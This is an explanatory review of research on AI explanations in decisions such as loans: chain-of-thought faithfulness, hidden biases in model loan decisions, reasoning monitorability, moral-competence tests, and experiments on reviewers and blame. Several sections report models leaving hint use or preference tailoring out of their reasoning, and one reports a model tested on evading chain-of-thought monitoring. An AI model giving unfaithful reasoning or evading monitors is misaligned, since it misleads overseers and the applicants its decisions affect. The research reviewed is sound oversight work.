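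In 2025 Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed account may still be incomplete.

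Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. These figures depend partly on what a researcher counts as a mention. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

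A keyword search also found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the figures alone don't show this, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it. An applicant would probably receive only the final answer, so the lower figure is closer to how often she would see such an acknowledgment.

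Tests that use exam hints are narrow. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that they plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour. Models also produce unfaithful reasoning without hints. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give a plausible argument each time.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used cues closer to those in office work. They gave 15 models questions on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrived either in the user's message or through a tool that had fetched it. The researchers then asked a stricter question than whether the reasoning mentioned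 the evidence, namely whether it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. Their measure of unrecorded influence is

share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 40% of those cases, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference with no record of this in the reasoning.

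On every model, the reasoning recorded the preference's influence on the decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when the model had to infer it from raw material. The rate of unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for the user's message. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less complete about the user's message. The record was poorest in the situation a lender faces when its model fetches bank statements and emails about an applicant.

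Training can make a model's stated reasoning more complete. *CRoS* (2026) gives an example in which seven models, trained in different ways, all changed a correct answer of 1 to a hinted answer of 0. Most justified 0 without mentioning the hint, but the model trained with the paper's own method wrote that the next number should match the provided answer, so a reviewer could see why it gave the wrong answer.

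### Undisclosed factors in loan decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for undisclosed influences on seven models' loan, hiring and university admission decisions. One language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers reported a factor if it had a statistically significant effect on acceptance rates and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed between versions.

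Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about religion. The stated reason for refusing one was that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, while the stated reason for approving the other was that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. When the decision changed between paired applications, only 12.4% of responses cited religion. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved more loans when the application showed better English or a more formal tone. The detected gender effects favoured women and the racial effects favoured minorities, as Karvonen and Marks had found in hiring.

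To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain factors. The method detected 85% of these biases and raised no false alarms when the model's reasoning stated the bias. However, the results are averages, and any small change in wording may change the decision on a borderline application, so the pair above does not prove that religion decided that case.

The method may also miss false statements, because it counts a factor as disclosed even if the reasoning mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast's chains of thought often dismissed factors this way, for example by calling an applicant's background irrelevant to the loan. If the background did affect the decision, the applicant would be worse informed than if the reasoning had left it out.

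### Monitorability

A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. Its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to detect the behaviour they are looking for. If the reasoning includes a plan to deceive a customer, a reviewer can detect that plan even if the reasoning omits other influences on the decision. Investigators have read agents' reasoning after incidents to look for this kind of evidence.

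*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. This is reassuring about long calculations and complicated plans, which a model may be unable to carry out without writing down the steps. But a model can probably decide on a one-page loan application without writing out its reasoning, so the finding offers less reassurance about the reasons it gives for a refusal. The same paper cites evidence that models often continue writing long after they have settled on an answer.

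Gema and colleagues measured how much a model's chain of thought helps a monitor. They asked a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to score how far each answer had been tailored to the user's preference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.71 to 0.73. Access to the chain of thought added at most 0.019, and made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained from the chain of thought in every condition, but by less than 0.03.

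Newer models may not be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would adopt and extend a design used in Astra until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

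### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, a hospital's model might put a patient near the top of the queue for kidneys, where everyone agrees he belongs. The model may have responded to how badly he needs the organ, or only to his file's resemblance to others it had seen near the top.

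According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues started from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it. The phrase "moral competence" was already in use for language models. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues defined it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, and criticised tests that score only the verdict. They proposed also scoring five skills, including identifying the morally relevant features of a case and recognising when more information is needed.

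Competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale, according to the *Nature* article, as quoted in an account by UAB, a co-author's university. This is plausible because a model that responds to need should also rank patients well in unfamiliar cases, while one that relies on resemblance may not.

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. A model may reproduce patterns of moral talk from its training data without reasoning about the problem, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral problems also involve many interacting considerations, some of which are irrelevant to the decision. And a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of holding one. Existing tests do little to address the facsimile problem. *Position* (2026) cites a review by Snoswell and colleagues, which found that evaluations of models'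 justifications usually rely on surface checks or subjective ratings, and do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

### Scoring how well a model defends its verdict

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) test whether a model can defend whatever verdict it reaches, which doesn't require an agreed right answer. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable option, and scored the reasoning before each verdict separately from the justification after it.

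A judge model first identifies the type of argument, using a catalogue by the philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors. Each type comes with critical questions. For an argument from consequences, one question is how likely the consequences are. The judge adapts the questions to the dilemma, and the tested model answers them. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then score each answer, and then the defence as a whole, on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether the claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether together they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. A defence fails if it completely fails to meet any one of the criteria. If the judges disagree about whether a defence failed, a person decides.

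| Model | Defences that failed on at least one criterion | Dilemmas with the same type of argument before and after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | not measurable |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
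| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

The answers were nearly always relevant, and most that failed gave insufficient grounds. Weak defences contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps", and usually qualified the original claim under questioning without contradicting it. Because a qualification can be a proper response to a good objection, the high failure rates are hard to interpret. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. Llama 3.3's answers often did not follow the required format, which affected its scores.

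The models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their later justifications. The difference was at most 0.037 on any criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and was not significant for the relevance of individual answers. The models had access to both texts when defending their reasoning but only one when defending their justifications, which may explain some of the gap.

The type of argument also differed between the reasoning and the justification in at least a fifth of dilemmas for every model measured. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to about 16% of the justifications. A reviewer who read only the justifications would therefore overestimate how often the reasoning relied on consequences. A single judge model made all these classifications, so some of the changes may be classification errors.

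For several models, nobody outside the company that developed the model can make this comparison properly. GPT-5.4 returns its reasoning encrypted, so Henselmans and colleagues could score only its justifications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro provide a summary of their reasoning, but the summary may be unfaithful to it.

Henselmans and colleagues take the generally good defences as evidence against a strong version of the facsimile problem, which holds that a model that only imitates moral reasoning could not defend its specific steps when questioned. But a model can also learn from its training text how people answer such questions, just as a good lawyer can defend a verdict she did not reach. The researchers did not change morally relevant facts in the dilemma to see whether the verdict changed. They also report that the same models failed tests of coherence in their moral verdicts,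 which they discuss in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), so the ability to defend a verdict is not enough for moral competence.

### How training and prompts change the reasons

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues examined where a model's stated reasons come from. They took everyday moral rules from online communities and had a separate model write opposite, self-interested versions. They then gave three small models extra training on one set or the other. The models had to make a choice in 100 dilemmas, such as whether to conceal or reveal favouritism at work. Two researchers classified a sample of the models' rationales without knowing which version of a model had written each one.

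When the original LLaMA model was given no further instructions, 40% of its sampled rationales cited rules or policy and another 40% cited moral principles. After training on the self-interested rules, 85% of its rationales appealed to self-interest, such as avoiding damage to a reputation. About 65% of Pixtral's rationales did the same after training, though many of its texts were incoherent. Qwen shifted less, and about 70% of its rationales still cited moral principles. The LLaMA percentages come from only 20 rationales for each condition.

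A system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to a model, could reverse these effects. Every version of LLaMA cited moral principles in all the sampled rationales when instructed to value honesty and fairness. Under the opposite instruction, 85% of the original model's rationales became self-interested. A lender could similarly change the reasons in its refusal letters by editing one paragraph of the system prompt, so a reviewer needs to see the prompt as well as the letters.

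Nguyen and colleagues also tried to trace the rationales back to the training data. Words linked to self-interest or concern for others appeared with similar relative frequency in the rationales and the data. But for the phrases that best distinguished the two kinds of training, the rankings in the data and the outputs were negatively correlated. The connection is therefore too loose to provide an audit trail for a particular decision.

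After training on self-interested rules, the LLaMA model gave flawed rationales that could be hard to detect. On a separate test set, 63.4% of its responses were wrong by the original rules but internally consistent, compared with 8.3% for the model without that training. Nguyen and colleagues note that such rationales are harder to contest than muddled ones.

### Judging an unfaithful justification on its merits

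Nguyen and colleagues accept that a model's rationale may be unfaithful, but reply that in an accountability relationship, a forum judges the account it receives, not processes it cannot observe. Babic and colleagues' comparison with an appeals court relies on the same idea.

If a model justifies refusing a loan by writing that the applicant's debts are too high for her income, a reviewer can check the figures and ask whether that is an acceptable ground for refusal. If the lender adopts the reason as its own, the reviewer can also check whether the lender applies it consistently, by looking for applicants with the same debts and income who got a loan. The consistency check requires the lender to adopt the reason, because the model may not follow the same reason in its next decision.

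Claude Sonnet 4 gave a reasonable justification for each of its two loan decisions. High debts can justify refusing a loan, and good creditworthiness can justify granting one despite them. A reviewer who judged each justification separately could accept both and never learn that a sentence about religion shifts the model's approvals. She might notice the inconsistency if she compared the files, but she still wouldn't know the cause, and the lender wouldn't know what to correct.

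The reply also understates what a forum can observe, since courts and auditors routinely ask for evidence that a stated reason was the real one. A reviewer with access to the model can lower the debts in the application and run it again, then restore them and change the sentence about religion. If the model still refuses the loan when the debts are lower, something else was enough to produce the refusal. The lender could still argue that the debts would have justified refusing the applicant, but it could not tell her that she would have got the loan without them.

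## Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers find unfair or wrong decisions

Most people who review refused loans will read the file, the model's recommendation and whatever explanation the software displays, then decide whether the refusal should stand. Few will rerun the model on altered applications. To correct a refusal based on postcode, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to the postcode and the people who live there, and reverse that refusal without also reversing sound ones. A reviewer may manage only part of this. For example, she may suspect that the model is unfair to a minority without knowing which of the fifty refusals on her desk to reverse.

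The participants in these experiments were clinicians and people recruited online. They mostly judged simple statistical models or image classifiers from 2018 to 2023, with explanations that listed weights or highlighted words or parts of an image. Reviewers who read a language model's written reasons might do better or worse.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge a model that predicted reoffending. It had learned from data on defendants in Broward County, as had Rudin's three rules. Each worker considered six defendants. For two of them, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. The worker saw each prediction with an explanation and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the software had made it fairly. Different workers received different kinds of explanation:

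- the weight of every input in the model
- for each of the defendant's characteristics, the share of past defendants with that characteristic who had the predicted outcome
- the changes that would have reversed the prediction, such as a different race
- the share of identical past defendants who had the predicted outcome

Workers rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others (p < 0.001). The last two kinds of explanation, which are about the particular defendant, tended to widen this gap. The clearest difference was between the counterfactual explanation and the list of weights (p = 0.02).

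Whether a worker objected also depended on whether she thought it fair to use race. About a third of the workers thought it was fair or were neutral, and they rated a model trained on the raw data no lower than one trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. The others, who thought it unfair, gave considerably lower ratings when the explanation stated that a defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white. This pattern became statistically significant only after the researchers added the workers' views to the analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the overall difference.

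The experiment had no group without explanations, so its results can rank the four kinds of explanation but cannot show that any of them is better than no explanation. The predictions that depended on race were also all borderline, with the model's confidence averaging only 52%. A worker who read that few matching cases supported a prediction may have called it unfair because the evidence was weak, without considering race.

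Dodge and colleagues' workers could see that race was one of the inputs, but reviewers often don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to rely on a planted spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. The cues included a hospital's tag on X-rays of children's hands and a blurred background. Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model didn't, so a reviewer could wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed when a model relied on the blur.

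Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious cues. The median answers, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were as follows.

| What participants saw | No warning, sound model | No warning, model using a cue | Warning, sound model | Warning, model using a cue |
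|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores opposed the faulty model. Concept scores measure how strongly a model's output depends on a specified feature, such as stripes, so they suit a person who already suspects a problem. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. The results are slightly more encouraging than that, because saliency maps and concept scores lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 among people who had no warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital whose reviewers were neutral might well keep using the model.

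*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether an explanation can reveal a cue that nobody has specified, and argues that some post-hoc methods may be able to do this. Even if they can, a reviewer would still have to recognise the cue in the explanation.

### Tracing unfairness to a proxy

Baum and colleagues supposed that their hiring manager might recognise a college as historically Black after reading that it had counted against April. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested a very similar case with 350 people recruited online. Participants read real microloan applications and predicted whether each borrower would repay on time, with advice from a model. The researchers had added an invented detail to each application. For some participants this was the borrower's gender, and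 for others it was the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In both versions the model was biased against women. In each round of ten applicants, it predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant.

When the chart showed gender, participants who saw it were more likely to call the model unfair than those who did not. When it showed the university, seeing it made no significant difference to whether they called the model unfair. They could see that a particular college counted heavily against an applicant, but most apparently did not connect this with her being a woman.

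With either version of the model, participants who saw the chart accepted fewer women, but no fewer men, than participants who saw only the prediction. So those who saw gender on the chart followed the bias more closely even though they recognised it more often. The written comments give some idea of why. People judged universities by reputation when they had no chart, and one objected to a college they had never heard of. Those who saw the chart tended to adopt the model's preferences, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them.

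People who worked with the model were still fairer than the model alone in every condition. The charts also made their decisions more accurate, but the researchers had assigned the invented genders so that women had the worse repayment record. A participant who followed the bias would therefore tend to score better. A real lender whose records contained such a pattern would face the same conflict between accuracy and fairness, and could not resolve it by measuring accuracy.

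### Overruling the right decisions

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their histories, test results and chest X-rays. Each clinician judged two cases unaided, three with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

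The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73%. The model's advice changed it by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Advice from | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have slightly improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased model, but the gain of about two points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without any advice.

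The heat maps for the model that relied on age did contain a clue, because they could highlight areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. But a heat map shows only which area mattered, not what about that area mattered. Since ribs lie over the lungs in a chest X-ray, clinicians could easily mistake a highlighted rib for highlighted lung. Jabbour explains the difficulty by saying that a clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating. Despite knowing a great deal about lungs, these clinicians may have known little about how image models go wrong.

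Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked whether explanations help people override wrong advice from an AI. They paid 600 people to guess whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, with a bonus for accuracy. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies with the same AI recommendations, six of which were wrong. All six errors followed a gender stereotype, labelling women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors.

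One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband", "wife" and "dance". To produce these explanations, the researchers trained two models on different vocabularies. They chose biographies on which both models agreed, so the groups differed only in the highlighting.

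In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that neither explanation made people more accurate. People who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the advice than people who saw job-relevant words, but they were no better at picking out the wrong recommendations. Their decisions were still fairer by the researchers' measure, which compares how often men and women in the same occupation get the wrong label. Seeing job-relevant words made decisions less fair because people accepted more of the stereotyped errors.

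Decisions can become fairer without becoming more accurate. Suppose a participant follows all the model's advice except for two of the women it labelled as teachers. She relabels both as professors and is right about one of them. This corrects one error and adds another, so accuracy stays the same, but two more women are labelled as professors.

| Mislabelled | Model alone | Participant |
|---|---|---|
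| Women professors | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Men professors | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Women teachers | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Men teachers | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Correct answers in total | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

The gap between women and men narrows for both occupations, although the participant has only replaced one error with another. This is an improvement for an employer who wants to spread mistakes evenly, but it doesn't help the woman professor whom the participant left classified as a teacher. An ethical review of her case would have failed.

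The design makes this result likely. Of the six women whom the model labelled as teachers, three were teachers, so a person who overrode such recommendations at random would be wrong as often as right. If most of the stereotyped recommendations had been errors, overriding them in the same way would have raised accuracy. Indiscriminate distrust can therefore help a reviewer only if the model is wrong in most of the cases she distrusts.

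### Reactions to the features on display

People in these experiments seem to have judged a model largely by whether a sensitive feature was visible. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, each model recommended the same occupations for the same people, but participants thought the advice less fair when they saw gendered words. The less fair they thought it, the more of it they overrode. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, people objected to a model that used gender openly but not to one that used universities to much the same effect.

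The lender could exploit this by replacing a model that used ethnicity with one that used postcode and refused the same people. The change would falsely reassure a reviewer who looked for ethnicity on the chart.

The participants' reaction is partly justified, because a woman has grounds for complaint if software assesses her by words like "wife", even when a better method would have given the same result. That complaint is about the procedure, while the researchers measured the outcomes. A reviewer needs to judge procedure and outcomes separately, because a model can use a sensitive feature without harming the group concerned. Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases in which including such features made Black people or women better off. They also cite studies in which people became more willing to accept a sensitive feature after learning that it made a model more accurate or equalised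 its error rates. People's objections to a feature may therefore rest partly on guesses about its consequences, which they will revise if they are given the figures.

A reviewer may also carry a model's bias into her later work. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after they lost access to the model. If this effect is general, an officer who spends a year reading plausible explanations from a biased model could become worse at judging the applications she handles alone.

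### Where explanations have helped

Explanations have helped in some experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study by Lai and Tan in which explanations made people much better at detecting deceptive texts, but they also cite a 2022 meta-study by Schemmer and colleagues which implies that most experiments found no significant gain in accuracy. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study gained most when they had the ordinary model's advice together with its heat maps.

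However, accuracy can rise even if reviewers catch none of a model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 70%. If explanations persuade her always to agree with the model, her accuracy will rise to 90%, but she will miss all of its mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that merely made people more compliant would also have improved accuracy.

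The evidence that explanations help is better when people who use them outperform the model itself, because they cannot do this by agreeing with it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that people did outperform the model when the explanations showed similar examples. Explanations that showed the influence of each feature lowered people's accuracy when the model was wrong. One plausible reason is that an example gives a reviewer something to compare with the current case. If the most similar past borrower had twice the applicant's income, she can see that the comparison is weak. A bar showing that income had a large influence gives her no similar way to tell whether it should have.

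*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes recent evidence suggesting that explanations improve people's reliance on AI only if people engage with the explanations enough to verify the AI's answers. This is easy in some tasks, such as answering trivia questions, where a reader may be able to check a supporting fact, and Goyal and colleagues cite work in which explanations helped people do so. However, a loan officer who reads that high debts counted against an applicant can check the size of the debts but not whether this applicant would have defaulted. Robbins's distinction between outputs that people can check and outputs that they cannot therefore helps predict where explanations will be useful, and much ethical review deals with outputs that people cannot check.

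Explanations do not always help experts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second gain was not significant. In another, 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual explanations to two kinds of attribution and reported understanding them better. Their ratings measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, but Schoeffer and colleagues' participants show how far people's opinion of a system can diverge from their ability to correct it.

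With language models, a reviewer reads an argument instead of a chart, and may find it both easier to check step by step and more persuasive. To separate these effects, an experiment has to compare the same model's advice with and without its reasoning, and include some advice that is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* makes the first comparison, randomly assigning 101 physicians to receive no advice, a model's standard output, a list of possible diagnoses, or a chain of thought. With only 23 to 30 physicians in each group, the study can reliably detect only fairly large effects. Diagnosis is also easier to test than fairness, because the researchers know the right answer. The chain of thought barely helped the language model that Gema and colleagues used as a monitor, but human reviewers may respond differently.

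### Simpler aids

A lender could show its officers how the model treats each group instead of explaining each decision. Goyal and colleagues tried this after participants had judged ten applicants. They told everyone that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. Some participants who saw applicants' universities also received a chart showing which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

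People who had no explanations changed neither their opinion of the model nor their decisions when they learned only the acceptance rates. Adding the chart of colleges led more of them to call the model unfair but did not make their decisions fairer. People who had explanations responded better when the model used universities. After learning the acceptance rates, with or without the chart, they accepted more women, which reduced the gap. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point among those who received both the rates and the chart.

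This improvement mostly offset the damage the explanations had done in the first round. Goyal and colleagues found that people who had explanations and disclosures did not differ significantly from people who had neither in how equally they treated men and women. For a lender that wants fairer decisions, the experiment is no reason to introduce the explanations, but it is some reason to add the group figures if its officers already have explanations.

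The figures probably had little effect by themselves because they describe a group, while participants had to decide about one applicant at a time. Someone who learns that a model accepts too few women still does not know which rejected women would have repaid. Participants also could not see the whole pool of applicants, so they could not easily pick out the best of those the model had turned down.

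Error rates by group would be more informative than acceptance rates. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the women who would have repaid and 15% of the men who would have. A difference in repayment between the groups could explain unequal acceptance rates, but it would not excuse refusing good borrowers twice as often because they are women. Lenders rarely have complete error rates, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

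Either kind of figure is more useful to a manager or an auditor than to the officer. A manager who sees the gap can have the developer test which inputs produce it and retrain the model. A manager who only rents the model can stop using it for these decisions. The officer can act on the gap only by approving some of the women the model rejected, and on this evidence, an explanation of each rejection would not help her choose which women to approve.

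## Experiments on whether explanations change whom people blame

An explanation that does not help a loan officer reverse a bad refusal may still affect whom people blame for it. If a newspaper reports the refusal, an explanation printed with the story could push readers towards blaming the company that built the model, the lender, the officer, the model itself or even the applicant.

Supporters of explainable AI expect explanations to direct blame to the people who built and used a system. In 2022, Lima and colleagues predicted that explanations produced after the decision could instead make the system look blameworthy and hide its developer's role.

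### How an explanation could shield a developer

If the lender's software gives the applicant's debts as its reason for refusing her, it seems to have acted for a reason. Lima and colleagues borrow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that blame responds to someone's reasons for acting. If the software's reason seems bad, people may blame the software much as they would blame an official who gave the same reason. Having reasons also suggests intent, and people usually assign more blame for intentional wrongs.

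The prediction can hold even if nobody thinks the software has intentions, because people also blame those who could have prevented a harm. Lima and colleagues cite evidence that people place too much trust in systems that explain themselves. People may blame software more for a bad decision if it seemed capable of making a good one.

Some of the blame might fall on the applicant. A counterfactual explanation could tell her that she would have got the loan if she had owned more property to secure it. This makes the refusal look avoidable, although she may not be able to afford more property. Developers choose which explanations people receive, so they could take advantage of both effects. Rubel and colleagues call it "agency laundering" when people use an algorithm to distance themselves from a morally suspect act.

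Lima and colleagues do not think the software or the applicant would deserve this blame. They supported the steps of their argument with earlier research, most of it on other questions, but did not test the argument as a whole. They recommended that developers prefer interpretable models and that any explanations avoid presenting the system as the decision-maker.

### The path model of blame

Several of the experiments draw on the path model of blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and his co-authors set out in 2014 (*A Theory of Blame*). On this model, a person who is deciding whom to blame goes through these steps:

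1. She notices that something has happened that violates a norm.
2. She works out who caused it.
3. She decides whether they did so intentionally.
4. If they did, she considers their reasons. Good reasons reduce blame and bad ones increase it.
5. If they did not, she asks whether they had an obligation to prevent the event and whether they had the capacity to.

An explanation could affect several of these steps. If readers learn that the loan decision depended on a postcode, they may conclude that the developer could and should have removed the postcode. If they learn only that the applicant's debts were high, they find out nothing about the developer.

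Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the model predicts people's judgments. They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI. The jurors also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. The model predicted which party would get more blame much better than it predicted how much. Among parties who had caused harm unintentionally, one that met more of the two conditions about prevention received at least as much fault as the other in 84.0% of comparisons, against 57.6% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. Parties that met the same conditions received shares within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37.3% of comparisons, against 26.9% by chance.

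### Explanations of hiring and medical decisions

In *Who Should I Blame*, Kim and Hinds (2006) studied how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect blame. People blamed the robot more when it was more autonomous. When the robot explained why it had made a mistake, people blamed its users less, which is the opposite of what supporters of explainable AI expect. This may still have been sensible. If the explanation showed that the users could not have prevented the mistake, the path model predicts that people should blame them less.

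Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) give that summary in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, which also reports their own three studies of the question, with 1,153 people recruited online. Participants read a short story about an AI system that made a harmful decision, then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved. The "user" was the organisation that had deployed the system, so its position was like the lender's.

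The 209 participants in the first study read about a technology firm's system that rejected a job applicant named Taylor. Some got no explanation for the rejection. Others read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, or that the system had rejected her because she was a woman.

The second study, with 406 participants, was set in a hospital. Taylor came to the emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, which are common symptoms of a heart attack, and the system classed her as non-critical. The scenario either gave no explanation for this, or attributed it to her having no earlier medical conditions or to her being a woman. After waiting eight hours, she either saw a doctor and received medication or died of a heart attack.

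Few organisations would admit to an illegal reason like this. The third study, with 538 participants, therefore added versions in which Taylor was African American and the system cited race, which doctors may lawfully consider in some decisions about kidney disease. It also added versions in which the symptoms pointed to kidney failure.

In a combined analysis of the three studies, an ordinary explanation made no difference to how much people blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation increased blame of the developer most and blame of the user somewhat less, but had almost no effect on blame of the AI system. The table gives the approximate share of the variation in blame ratings that each factor accounted for, excluding variation due to the other factors.

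| Factor | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of explanation, study 1 | 1% (not significant) | 17% | 8% |
| Type of explanation, study 2 | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Type of explanation, study 3 | 0% (not significant) | 7% | 1% |
| Whether the patient died, study 2 | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Whether the patient died, study 3 | 4% | 3% | 8% |

Participants noticed the explanations, since they rated the systems that gave one as better at explaining themselves. The combined sample had about 380 people in each group, which gave the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings vary). The experiments therefore make a large effect unlikely, but they could easily have missed a very small one.

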